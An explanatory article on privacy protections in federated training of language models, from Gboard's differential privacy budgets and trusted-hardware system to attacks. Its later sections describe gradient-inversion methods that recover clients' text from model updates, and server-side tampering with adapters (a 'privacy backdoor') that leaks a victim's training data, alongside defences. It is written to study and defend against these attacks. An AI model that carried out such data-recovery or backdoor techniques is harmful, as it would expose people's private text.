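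Google took years to apply secure aggregation to Gboard's language models. The first model to combine it with differential privacy, for US English, launched in June 2023. Training with secure aggregation was noticeably slower. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers more than twenty models, only two of which used it.

Secure aggregation does not protect the sum itself. If one phone in the group typed a rare word, the server may be able to tell that somebody typed it, though not who. The finished model may also memorise the word and suggest it to strangers.

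### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks all of one user's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

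The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. S can be any set of models, such as those that complete "my door code is" with a particular number. Differentially private training must be almost as likely to produce such a model without the user's data as with it.

The *privacy budget*, ε, sets how close the two probabilities must be, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Google sets δ to 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion, for Gboard. Leaving δ aside, one person's data can shift the odds of any conclusion about them by at most a factor of e^ε. This factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8.

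Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain person's phone took part in training. Studying the model could raise that estimate to at most 2.7% if ε is 1, but to as much as 97% if ε is 8. Both figures are upper limits, and an actual attack may fall well short of them.

### Clipping and noise

Gboard's training achieves differential privacy by changing how the phones and server compute the average:

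1. Each phone measures the overall size of its update, ‖Δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If this exceeds a limit C, the phone shrinks the whole update to fit: Δ′ = Δ × min(1, C/‖Δ‖). With C = 5, an update of (6, 8) has size 10, so the phone halves it to (3, 4).
2. The server adds up the clipped updates. No phone can move this sum by more than C.
3. The server adds random noise to every parameter in the sum. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation zC, where z is the *noise multiplier*.
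4. The server divides by the number of phones and applies the result to the model.

Xu and colleagues chose C = 5 for the British English model, with z = 7 and at least 6,500 phones in each round. In the simplest version of the method, the noise in each entry of the sum would have a standard deviation of 35, seven times the most any phone could contribute. Dividing the sum by 6,500 would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.005.

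Using more phones therefore allows stronger privacy at about the same accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that 500 phones with z = 0.54 produced a model about as accurate as 6,500 phones with z = 7. The noise in the average is the same in both cases, but with 6,500 phones, thirteen times as much noise in the sum hides each phone's contribution.

The usual way to calculate ε assumes that the server picks phones at random, which lowers ε because an attacker cannot know who took part. Google cannot assume this for Gboard, since phones join when they are charging and on wi-fi. It instead uses DP-FTRL, an algorithm that adds noise to the running total of all the updates so far and does not need random selection. With DP-FTRL, ε depends on how often any one phone takes part and how many rounds pass in between. A timer on each phone enforces a gap between its contributions, which ranged from two to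 six days for the 2023 next-word models.

### The budgets Google has reported

Google began clipping updates and adding noise in 2020, for the Spanish model in Spain, but without a formal guarantee. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, February 2022) announced a new version that had one. According to Xu and Zhang, it was the first production neural network trained directly on users' data to be announced with such a guarantee. By early 2024, Google had launched more than 30 Gboard language models with formal guarantees, in at least 15 countries. It also required a formal guarantee for every future model trained on users' data.

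The table gives the budgets of four models. The last two columns are calculated from ε and leave δ aside.

| Model | ε | Largest shift in odds | Highest a 1% suspicion could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish in Spain, 2022 | 8.9 | 7,300 | 98.7% |
| Portuguese in Portugal, 2023 | 13.69 | 880,000 | 99.99% |
| US English, 2023 | 4.49 | 89 | 47% |
| Portuguese in Brazil, 2024 | 0.994 | 2.7 | 2.7% |

The difference between the two Portuguese models comes largely from the number of phones. Portugal had an estimated 830,000 available, so each could be reused soon and take part in up to 8 of the 530 rounds. Brazil had about 16.6 million by the 2023 estimate. For the 2024 Brazilian model, Google used over 12,000 phones per round and let each take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. Google also used an improved form of DP-FTRL, which alone reduced ε from 5.37 to 3.42 in Spain.

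Xu and Zhang call ε = 10 reasonable and ε = 1 strong, following a common guide. But ε = 10 allows the odds to shift by a factor of 22,000, which permits near certainty, so calling it reasonable needs some defence. They argue that attacks in practice extract less than the worst case allows. The formal bound also covers an attacker who sees the model after every round, which most attackers never will. Xu and colleagues add that the US Census Bureau accepted a weaker guarantee for its own data. These are good reasons to prefer ε = 10 to no guarantee, but the evidence of protection at that level comes mainly from tests of known attacks, and the formal guarantee means much by itself only for the models near ε = 1.

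The models trained with noise were about as useful as the earlier ones, which had no differential privacy. US English users picked the private model's suggestions 0.39% less often than the earlier model's, while Brazilian Portuguese users picked them 0.18% more often. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because Google had pretrained the private models on public web text. In the British English tests, this pretraining reduced the number of training rounds needed by about 1,000, which also lowered the privacy budget.

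### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers everything one device contributes, however much its owner types. A guarantee for single messages would be much weaker. If it held at ε = 0.1 for each message and someone typed their address in 100 messages, the guarantee for the address would be only ε = 10. People who share a tablet get slightly more protection than the stated figure implies, and someone with two participating phones gets less.

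Text that many people type has no such protection. Zhang and colleagues want the models to learn common patterns, and differential privacy permits this because the model would learn them without any one person. But a secret can also be common. If 5,000 employees type the name of an unannounced product, the keyboard may learn to suggest it to people outside the company. The name belongs to the company, and removing any one employee's phone would barely change the result. (The same limits make it harder for a model to learn from small groups of users.)

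Each budget also covers only one training run. Google trains separate models to suggest words and to re-rank them, and the same phone may contribute to both. Xu and colleagues report most budgets as ρ, the measure used in zero-concentrated differential privacy. A smaller ρ means a stronger guarantee, and the values for separate runs add up. The two German models have ρ of 0.48 and 0.89, so a phone that contributed to both has a combined budget of 1.37, and more if Google retrains either model on that phone's data. The reported budgets also exclude the runs Google used to tune its settings.

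The largest gap before 2026 was that nobody outside Google could check these guarantees. The phone clips its own update, but Google's server adds the noise. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, point out that companies have a reason to cheat, because less noise makes a better model. They cite a report that one component of Apple's differential privacy framework ran with the protection switched off. The claim is second-hand and the cause may have been a mistake, but the component's users would have had no easy way to notice.

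### The system announced in October 2026

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the memory of the program running there and can sign a statement containing a fingerprint of the program. This signed statement, called an *attestation*, lets a phone check what a server is running before sending it any data.

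Google tried this hardware on simpler keyboard tasks first. Sun and Sun (2024), in *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics*, described using it to find words that people type but Gboard doesn't know. By March 2025, this work covered more than 900 languages, according to InfoQ (2025). Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, then used the technology to study how people use generative AI on their phones.

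On 2 October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced that the hardware now trained models as well. A technical paper of the same name by Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explains how:

1. Engineers write the training program. Google publishes it in a public log, together with fingerprints of the software that will run it.
2. A phone prepares its training data and fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs inside TEEs. The phone checks that the public log lists the key service's software and the policy naming the programs that may use the data.
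3. The phone encrypts the data, binds it to that policy and uploads it. It has no further work to do.
4. When training begins, a TEE on the server asks for the decryption key. The key service checks which program the TEE is running and releases the key only if the policy permits that program.
5. The program trains the model inside a group of TEEs, with clipping and noise, and releases only the results that the published code allows. Anyone can read the code to check that these results have enough noise.
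6. The keys expire after a set time, such as 30 days, and then no program can decrypt the data. Daly and colleagues describe this limit as "best-effort".

The design also has to stop an operator from crashing the program repeatedly, making it redo a round with fresh noise each time, and averaging the results to cancel the noise. The key service therefore records the latest release, and a crashed program cannot restart from a state saved before it. For example, a program that publishes a model every 10 rounds and fails in round 206 can restart from its saved state at any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one.

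Google can keep some of the code secret. An engineer may load an unpublished procedure that processes each user's data separately. The formal guarantee still holds, because the public part of the program limits how much each user can change the result.

### What the new system improved

Daly and colleagues compared the old and new systems in three experiments: one on a Japanese model, one on an English model and a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group.

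| | Earlier system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese: devices that contributed | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Japanese: time to gather contributions | 38 days | About 6 days |
| English: most rounds for one device, out of 5,000 | 8 | 3 |
| English: noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| Live test, English: budget ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Live test, English: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

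Coverage rose because each phone now only has to upload its data once. In the earlier system, 35.5 million devices were available at some point during the Japanese run, but the server never sent work to 20.5 million of them, and another 6.5 million never finished the work they received. The server was also more likely to choose devices that were often available, or available at unpopular hours. It now uses all the uploads equally.

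Equal use also saves privacy budget. The server has all the data before training starts, so it can spread each device's turns as far apart as possible. The English model could then meet the same budget with 46% less noise.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Daly and colleagues write in their abstract that models are more accurate under smaller privacy budgets. In the live test, however, people typed at about the same speed as before and corrected about as many words. Google used the improvement to strengthen privacy. Less noise at the same budget should allow a more accurate model, but the live test did not show one. Daly and colleagues tried only one configuration per model, so tuning may help.

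The budget fell to a third of its former size in ρ, but by less in ε. In Xu and colleagues' conversions, ρ = 0.25 corresponds to ε = 4.49 and ρ = 0.61 to ε = 7.31. With the same δ, the English model's ε therefore fell from a little above 7.3 to a little below 4.5. The Brazilian model of 2024 had a much stronger guarantee, at ε = 0.994. The new system's main advance is that outsiders can check the figure.

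### How much trust moves to hardware

The text that people type now leaves their phones in encrypted form. Google's staff should not be able to decrypt it, but Google originally promised that the text would stay on the phone. Kairouz and colleagues' 2019 survey, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, defines federated learning as requiring raw data to stay with the client, so the new system would not count. In 2024, Daly and colleagues proposed a definition that includes the new system. It allows data to be stored anywhere, as long as clients keep control over the data and over which programs may use it.

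The new definition suits Google, but there is a good argument for it. The purpose of keeping text on the phone was always to limit what others could learn. In the earlier system, Google's servers could technically read individual updates whenever secure aggregation was off, and users could not check the noise. In the new system, a user who trusts the hardware can rule out both problems.

Users have to trust AMD and Intel, which make the processors, to isolate memory properly and to protect the keys that sign attestations. Someone outside Google also has to read the published programs, because most users never will.

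A failure could also be more serious than in the earlier system, where an intruder on the server could read the updates that arrived during the break-in. In the new system, anyone who defeated the TEEs or the key service could read the uploaded training data from every phone whose key had not expired. In the Japanese run, that could have been up to 17.8 million uploads.

Apple reduced its dependence on any one manufacturer when it extended Private Cloud Compute, its system for running large models on users' requests, to Google's data centres. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that any component that could leak user data must pass checks that rely on at least two independent vendors. A flaw in one vendor's checks alone should therefore not expose the data.

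### Side channels

TEEs do not isolate a program completely. A program can leak information through *side channels*, such as how long it runs or how much memory it uses. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues at Google, March 2026) describes several side channels that a dishonest insider could use to get around differential privacy. The team studied programs that count things, such as how many people use each app, on the same kind of platform.

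One clue was the length of encrypted messages. Several machines each count part of the data and send their partial tables to a central machine. Encryption hides a table's contents, but the table gets longer when someone contributes a category that nobody else has. An insider who controlled the other contributions could learn something about one person's data from the change in length. Memory use gave a similar clue, because a growing table uses more memory at predictable points.

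Bell-Clark and colleagues used randomness to address both problems. They padded the messages by a random length, calculated in the same way as other differentially private noise, and added this to Google's open-source library. The overhead is small for large tables and halves each time the number of categories doubles. For memory, they proposed enlarging the table at slightly random moments.

They left other side channels for future research, including the timing of messages and the pattern in which a program reads its memory. An attacker would generally need complete control of the host machine to observe memory patterns. These patterns could matter for language models because looking up a word's parameters accesses a memory location that depends on the word. Message length may matter less in training, since updates to a given model are normally the same size. The published code can prove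 how much noise is added to a model before its release, but not that no data leaks while the program runs.

### Models too large for a phone

All these guarantees apply to very small models. The 2023 keyboard models had 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, depending on their vocabulary, and were simple recurrent networks, an older design than the one chat models use. The TEE system has so far trained models with up to 10 million parameters, and the smallest Llama 3 model has 800 times as many.

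Phones no longer set this limit, because servers now do the training. But large models need graphics processors, and few can run as TEEs. Ge and colleagues found that training language models entirely inside an ordinary processor's TEE took 8 to 9.2 times as long as training them on graphics processors. Cryptographic proofs that the training followed the rules could remove the need for special hardware, but they can slow training more than a thousandfold, even for a model with 10 million parameters.

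Ge and colleagues proposed a compromise in which ordinary graphics processors do most of the computation. A trusted execution environment (TEE) adds the noise and recomputes a random sample of the results to catch cheating. This increased training time for language models by only 4.4% to 14.9%. The method would let a regulator check a company that already holds its customers' data, but it would not suit Gboard, because the data is exposed on the unprotected graphics processors.

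Google and Apple already run large models in protected hardware. Google's Private AI Compute uses this hardware for requests too demanding for a phone. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) describes a public record of the system's server software and an independent audit. But these systems run models that are already trained. Training a large model on private text is a separate problem, and companies have found several ways to avoid doing it directly.

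A large public model can help train a small private one. In *Can Public Large Language Models Help Private Cross-device Federated Learning?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first trained phone-sized models to match the predictions of a 2-billion-parameter model on public text. They then trained these models privately on posts from a programming forum, treating each author as a client. At ε = 1.77, a model with no public training predicted 20.5% of tokens correctly. Ordinary pretraining on public text raised this to 27.3%, and learning from the large model did as well or better with 1% of the public text.

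Large language models can also generate the training text. PulseAugur's *Google AI uses synthetic data and federated learning to enhance Gboard privacy*, a machine-written summary of a Google post, reports that Google uses such text to improve Gboard's predictions and corrections. If the model generating the text was trained only on public data, this uses none of the privacy budget, but the text can only imitate what people type.

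Differentially private synthetic text can be closer to real user text. A developer trains a large model on private text with clipping and noise, then has it write new text. Anything computed from a differentially private result keeps the same guarantee, so the developer can use the new text any number of times without further privacy loss. People can also read it and remove harmful material. However, the noise removes rare but useful details, and the large model still has to train on private text somewhere. Google researchers have studied this method for several years, and the 2026 paper by Daly and colleagues mentions early work on generating synthetic data inside the new system.

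In a method Apple described in April 2025, a language model first writes a large set of invented emails. Phones whose owners have agreed to share analytics receive numerical summaries of some of these emails, compare them with a few of the owner's recent emails, and pick the closest match. Differential privacy lets Apple learn which invented emails were picked most often without learning which one any given phone picked. Apple can then use the popular ones to produce more realistic text for training and testing, without training the large model on private text. For its custom emoji, Apple asks phones whether a certain phrase has appeared in users' requests, and a phone sometimes sends a random answer instead of the true one. Both techniques show Apple what is common among its users but reveal little about what only a few people write.

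## Recovering participants' text from model updates

Google added secure aggregation, noise and trusted hardware to its keyboard because a model update can reveal the text used to compute it. Without such protections, an attacker can try to reconstruct the training data from an update, which is called gradient inversion.

The server's operator can try to recover text from each client's update separately. Other clients see only the average of the updates, and averaging used to prevent the recovery of exact text. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) acted as one client and recovered other clients' sentences word for word from the average, showing that averaging does not always protect clients from one another.

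### Why an update contains text

A language model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The length of a row is the model's *hidden dimension*, d. It is 768 for Pythia-160M, a small open model, and 4,096 for the larger GPT-J-6B.

As in McMahan and colleagues' bag-of-words example, only the embedding rows for tokens in the client's text have non-zero gradients, so the update reveals which tokens the client used. Averaging clients' updates does not remove this leak, because the average has a non-zero row for every token that any client used. In a test on 128 film-review sentences, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 866 of the 921 distinct tokens with no false positives.

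Some models, including GPT-2, also use the embedding table to predict the next token. Prediction gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so training adjusts every row of the table and leaves no zero rows in the update. On GPT-2 the attack still found 875 of 906 tokens, but about four in five of the tokens it listed were wrong.

Other layers reveal more than a list of words. Most of them multiply an input by a table of weights. The gradient for one neuron's weights is the neuron's input multiplied by a single number, the error signal, which measures how much the loss would change if the neuron's output changed. Suppose the input is (2, 5) and the error signal is 0.3. The gradient for the weights is then (0.6, 1.5). If the neuron also adds a constant, called a bias, to its output, the gradient for the bias is 0.3. Anyone who sees both gradients can divide the weight gradient by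 the bias gradient to recover the input, (2, 5).

This no longer works when the update includes a second input. If that input is (4, 1) with an error signal of 0.1, the two weight gradients add up to (1.0, 1.6) and the two bias gradients to 0.4. Dividing the first sum by the second gives (2.5, 4.0), which matches neither input. A real update mixes hundreds or thousands of tokens, which the attacker has to separate.

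The mixture has a useful mathematical property. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, write the gradient of a weight matrix as

G = ZᵀE

where Z has one row for each of the T tokens, containing that token's input to the layer, and E has one row for each token's error signals. Every column of G is therefore some combination of the same T input vectors. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns, so the rank of G is at most T, however large the matrix is.

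### The limit on earlier attacks

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced gradient inversion in 2019, using images. They began with random pixels, computed the gradient those pixels would produce, and adjusted the pixels until it matched the participant's gradient. This works less well on text, because a slight error that would hardly matter in a pixel produces a different token. Later attacks used a language model to favour plausible sentences, or recovered the words first and then searched for their order. These attacks did poorly on large batches.

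In 2024 Petrov and colleagues published DAGER, which uses the rank of the gradient to test tokens one by one. Suppose each input vector has three numbers and a client's text has two tokens, with vectors (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Every column of the gradient is a combination of these two vectors, so its third number equals twice the first plus the second. A vocabulary token with the vector (1, 1, 1) doesn't fit this pattern, so the client did not use it. In a model with hundreds of dimensions, a wrong token is very unlikely to pass the test by chance. Applying the same test in a later layer helps recover the order of the tokens, because each token's vector there also depends on the tokens before it.

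If the client's text has a third token, with the vector (0, 0, 1), combinations of the three vectors can produce any set of three numbers, so every token in the vocabulary passes the check. DAGER therefore stops working as the number of tokens approaches d.

Clients reach this limit with little data. With Pythia-160M, four clients that each train on eight sentences of eight tokens contribute 256 tokens in total, well below the limit of 768. If each trains on 16 sentences of 16 tokens, the total is 1,024 and the test excludes nothing. Samples in Ye and colleagues' general instruction dataset averaged 184 tokens, so five of them would exceed the limit for Pythia-160M, and 23 would exceed it for a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096.

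DAGER was mainly a threat from the server because an update from one client's small batch may stay under the limit, while an average over many other clients' updates, which a client might read, usually exceeds it.

### Subtracting the sentences already recovered

The attacker in Shrikanth and colleagues' experiments is an ordinary client that follows the protocol. It divides the change in the shared model over a round by the learning rate to get the average gradient, then removes its own contribution. If five clients' gradients for one parameter average 6 and the attacker's own is 2, the other four add up to 5 × 6 − 2 = 28, an average of 7.

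The attack then repeats three steps on this remainder:

1. *Guess.* The attacker builds candidate sentences from the list of tokens, one token at a time. It prefers continuations that the model considers fluent and that fit the gradient of the output layer. When a client trains on "the cat sat on the mat", the row for "mat" in that layer moves towards the model's internal state after "the cat sat on the". The attacker has the same model, so it can compute that state and look for it.
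2. *Check.* The attacker computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced. If the sentence really was in the training data, its gradient should be present in the remainder at the same strength for each of its words. Words that also occur in other sentences give distorted readings, so the attack requires at least three words to agree, including one near the end.
3. *Subtract.* The attacker removes the gradients of all confirmed sentences and starts again. With fewer sentences in the mixture, the others become easier to find.

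In the test with 128 film-review sentences, the first pass recovered 51. Seven more passes recovered another 49, so subtraction almost doubled the total. Without the evidence from the output layer, the attack recovered nothing.

The attack gets past DAGER's limit partly through subtraction and partly by using a layer inside the model that is wider than the hidden dimension. At that layer, the limit applies to the number of distinct tokens, which grows more slowly than the total because ordinary text repeats tokens. The 128 sentences had up to 2,048 tokens but only 921 distinct ones.

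Shrikanth and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B on film reviews, emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron and medical papers from PubMed. Their main tests used 4 to 32 clients with 8 to 128 sentences each. The headline result is exact recovery of up to 80.2% of sentences from averages with as many as four times more tokens than the hidden dimension. Individual results on Pythia-160M show how quickly recovery falls as the average grows:

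| Text | Sentences | Maximum tokens in each | Total tokens ÷ d | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 16 | 2.7 | 78% |
| Enron emails | 128 | 16 | 2.7 | 96% |
| PubMed papers | 128 | 16 | 2.7 | 91% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 8 | 5.3 | 41–43% |
| Enron emails | 512 | 16 | 10.7 | 9% |
| PubMed papers | 512 | 16 | 10.7 | 15% |

The fourth row gives a range because the test had two versions, one with 64 clients and one with four clients that had larger batches. The results were similar, so spreading the same number of sentences over more clients gave little extra protection.

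The sentences recovered from the Enron emails included names, telephone numbers, a street address and a mention of a doctor's appointment. The attack does not reveal which client a sentence came from, but text like this often identifies its author. On the two Pythia models, recovering up to 64 sentences took only half a minute to 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

The paper's abstract reports "100% precision", meaning that every sentence the attack accepted was genuine. This held for short text, but precision fell to 80% on 64-token Enron excerpts and to 66.7% at 96 tokens. The paper also gives DAGER a score of zero at every size, even below DAGER's limit. DAGER cannot recover the last token of a sentence, because the model predicts nothing after it, so the paper counts an otherwise perfect sentence as a failure. In tests by Kalikman and colleagues, which left the last token out of the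 scoring, DAGER scored between 86 and 94 out of 100. The new attack's real advantage over DAGER is at sizes above that limit.

### How far the attack reaches real systems

The attack needs the gradients of the embedding table, the output layer and a layer in the model's first block. Clients send these when they train the whole model. When they train LoRA adapters, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments, they keep those layers frozen and send no gradients for them, so the attack cannot work in its present form.

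The attack also depends on a particular architecture. A language model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. In Pythia and GPT-J, both layers receive the block's input directly. The input to the first feed-forward layer therefore depends only on the token itself, and the attacker can compute it for any token. In most current models, including Llama and Mistral, the feed-forward layer receives the attention layer's output, which already includes information from neighbouring tokens.

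A reduced version of the attack runs on such models but is much weaker. Across 12 tests on GPT-2, it accepted 57 sentences, of which 38 were exactly right. It recovered only one of 128 film-review sentences from GPT-2, while the full attack recovered 100 from Pythia in a test of the same size. On Mistral 7B it recovered seven of 32 sentences, with a total far below the old limit.

Longer text is also harder to recover. Most of the tests used sentences cut to 8 or 16 tokens. On Enron emails, the attack recovered everything at up to 48 tokens but much less at 96. Patient notes and customers' letters are usually longer than that.

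It is less clear how much local training a client can do before the attack fails. The attack assumes that each client computes one gradient from the model it received, as in the scheme that FedAvg replaced. In FedAvg, the client's model changes with every local step, so later gradients no longer match the ones the attacker computes. Yet Shrikanth and colleagues found the same recovery in 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps. This may be because the model barely changed during local training, which would make several steps on the same data nearly equivalent to one larger step. Long training on fresh text should be much harder to invert.

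The attack would probably not work against the three American nuclear-weapons laboratories, even though they are few, exchange whole models and all take part in every round, which would help an attacker. They use Llama models, not the Pythia and GPT-J models from the tests, and they spread about 2 billion tokens over eight rounds. If they went through the text once, each average combined about 250 million tokens. The largest average in the Pythia and GPT-J tests combined 65,536, and recovery was already close to zero for the largest averages. The attack would not work against Gboard either, since each round averages updates from thousands of phones and adds noise. It is most plausible when a few institutions train a whole model together, exchange updates after small batches and add no noise.

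### Whether secure aggregation helps

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but it does not protect against an attacking client, which never sees individual updates and needs only their average. The server also sees that average, so its operator could in principle run the same attack.

The protocol still makes the server's task harder. The operator has to separate all the clients' text at once, whereas without the protocol it could attack one client's batch at a time and stay below DAGER's limit. How much this helps depends on how many tokens are in the sum. Thousands of phones contribute many tokens, but three hospitals with small batches may not.

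An attacking client needs to see the shared model after each round. Google's 2026 system for Gboard happens to prevent this, because phones upload their data once and take no part in the training rounds. Hospitals that train locally have to receive the new model each round, so they need some other protection.

### Reading one client's update through noise

Adding random noise is the other usual protection. Shrikanth and colleagues added noise to the shared gradient in the test where they had recovered 100 sentences, and they then recovered none at any noise level they tried. Noise disrupts the check on candidate sentences, which requires close agreement.

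That result shows that noise stops this attack, but the information may still be in the gradients. DAGER has the same weakness because its rule for rejecting tokens must hold almost exactly, yet Kalikman and colleagues found a way to recover text from noisy gradients using the same underlying property. Their attack measures how far a vector is from obeying the rule and gradually adjusts the vector to reduce that distance. It combines evidence from 15 layers, so errors in any one layer matter less, and it picks the nearest real token only at the end.

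The attacker is an honest-but-curious server that sees one client's gradient and knows the number and length of the client's sequences. The table shows results for Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 16-token passages from Wikipedia. The score measures how many tokens the original and the reconstruction have in common, ignoring order. A perfect score is 100. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise added to each entry of the gradient.

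| Noise level | DAGER, one passage | Kalikman and colleagues, one passage | Kalikman and colleagues, eight passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 98.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 19.4 |

At the highest noise level, a single passage remained mostly readable, but eight passages together did not, and much of their score of 19.4 may come from common words. Rounding the gradients to 16-bit numbers, which many systems do to save memory, also reduced DAGER's score to zero but lowered the new attack's score only from 99.1 to 94.5.

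Kalikman and colleagues describe these reconstructions as the first to succeed in settings defended by differential privacy. Their experiment added noise without clipping or a privacy budget, so the results do not contradict any formal guarantee. They show that a small amount of noise can stop every attack a developer tests but fail to stop a later one.

The attack is still subject to the earlier limit on the number of tokens, and Kalikman and colleagues left secure aggregation for future work. Secure aggregation should be a serious obstacle because it would mix many clients' tokens together.

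### Servers that tamper with the model

The attackers described so far follow the protocol, but a malicious server can alter the model it sends out to make clients' text easier to recover from their updates. Feng and Tramèr showed in 2024 that a corrupted pretrained model can leak the data that someone later uses to fine-tune it. Two attacks from 2026 extend this idea to the small adapters that most federated language-model projects exchange.

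Adapters limit what an honest-but-curious server can learn. DAGER works only when the number of tokens does not exceed the adapter's rank, which is often between 1 and 64. At rank 16, for example, a 17-token sentence is too long.

*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gets around this by tampering with both the frozen base model and the LoRA adapter. The altered model passes tokens through its layers almost unchanged and marks each position in the text with large numbers. Each column of an adapter matrix then responds to one position, and that column's gradient reveals the token there. An adapter of rank 4 reveals four tokens per layer, so four layers are enough for a 16-token sentence.

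On RoBERTa, a model used for classifying text, the server reconstructed single sentences perfectly or almost perfectly. When a client trained on 64 sentences at once, the server still recovered between 41.6% and 52.2% of the tokens, depending on the dataset. The doctored model puts every text into the same category, so it is useless as a classifier. Sami and colleagues argue that phones train in the background, unobserved, and that one round is enough to take the data. That is plausible for phones, but a hospital that tested the model before training on patient records would notice the fault at once.

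*From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that is harder to notice. The server leaves the base model unchanged and tampers with one adapter, placed just after the embedding table. The adapter contains a layer of neurons that each respond to a very narrow range of inputs. Ideally, each training sample activates one neuron that no other sample activates. The server can then recover the sample by dividing the change in that neuron's weights by the change in its bias, as in the example of (2, 5).

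The adapter adds the same amount to every number in a token's vector. The model's next step subtracts the average of those numbers, which cancels the addition, so the rest of the model behaves as if the adapter were not there. In tests on GPT-2 at three levels of heterogeneity, accuracy with the attack ranged from 1.1 points lower to 0.7 points higher than without it.

The attack also works against secure aggregation. The server sends the working adapter only to its victim and gives the other clients a version whose neurons almost never activate. The other clients then add almost nothing to that part of the sum, so the sum reveals the victim's update.

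Shi and colleagues tested this with ten clients that had 800 samples each, using four models, including Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Across models and datasets, the server recovered between 53% and 80% of the victim's samples, although the abstract gives the range as 59% to 79%. With the simplest training method, the recovered text was nearly exact. With AdamW, which developers more often use for language models, the text kept much of its meaning but had many wrong words, such as "argues" repeatedly replacing "and" in one example.

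This attacker must be able to design part of the adapter, including an unusual rule for when neurons activate, and send different versions to different clients. It also needs sample text similar to the victim's. When Shi and colleagues prepared the attack with general questions and used it on medical ones, recovery fell as low as 24.5%. The memorising layer cannot itself be a LoRA adapter, because the compression would destroy the stored text, but the rest of the model can use LoRA.

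Clients can defend themselves by inspecting the model they receive. A simple program could detect the adapter's many identical rows and unusual biases, and Shi and colleagues recommend such checks before training. Clients could also compare fingerprints of their models, which would reveal that the server had sent one of them a different model. Neither check reduces the model's accuracy, but a more careful attacker might disguise the identical rows.

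### What the defences cost

Clipping the updates gave no protection on its own. Shrikanth and colleagues still recovered 100 of 128 sentences, because clipping shrinks the whole gradient without changing the relative sizes of its values. FedAdam, one of the alternatives to FedAvg that Ye and colleagues tested, stopped the attack. In the first round, it moves every parameter by nearly the same amount, which discards the relative sizes that the attack relies on. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed.

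Noise has stronger support as a defense. Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 with different amounts of noise and gave it a multiple-choice test. Accuracy hardly changed until the noise level exceeded 0.01, and it approached random guessing at 1. They ran their attack only at noise levels up to 0.001. Some level between 0.001 and 0.01 may therefore block the attack with little loss of accuracy, but they did not test this.

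Larger amounts of noise have a lasting effect on training. As a model approaches its best parameters, the true gradient shrinks but the noise does not, so the noise keeps pushing the model away from them. In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (2026) derive an upper limit on the resulting drop in performance, which grows with the square of the noise. The proof assumes a much simpler loss function than a language model has, and the actual drop may be well below the limit. They propose adding noise only at right angles to the gradient, so that each step still makes some progress in the right direction. They tested this on images, including chest X-rays, but not on text.

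Noise harms the model most when the network is small. In Gboard's British English training, the noise in each round was averaged over at least 6,500 phones. If ten hospitals used the same settings to hide each hospital's contribution, the noise in the average would be 650 times larger and would probably ruin the model. Hospitals can instead hide each patient's contribution, which takes much less noise because each hospital has many patients. That would protect individual patients, but the other members of the network could still learn whatever a hospital's records have in common.

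The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it to the sum, as in Gboard's earlier system, other clients see only the noisy result, but the server's operator still receives clean updates unless secure aggregation hides them. To protect itself from the server, a client has to add noise before sending its update, and the noise from all the clients then accumulates in the shared model. Secure aggregation allows a compromise in which each client adds a small share of the noise and the server sees only a total that contains enough of it. The server in Shi and colleagues' attack would undo part of this protection by suppressing every client's update except its victim's, so clients would still need to check the model before training it.

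## Extracting private text from the finished model

Even if nobody can read the clients' updates, the finished model may repeat text the clients wrote. Anyone who can query the model can try to recover that text, an attack researchers call *training data extraction*.

### Memorisation

Training raises the probability that a language model assigns to its training text. That is the purpose of training for common phrases, but the model learns nothing useful from a phone number that appears in one email, and it can only make the right digits more probable by storing them in some form. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) named this *unintended memorisation* in *The Secret Sharer*. They found that it happens while the model is still improving on text it has not seen, so the usual remedies for overfitting do not prevent it.

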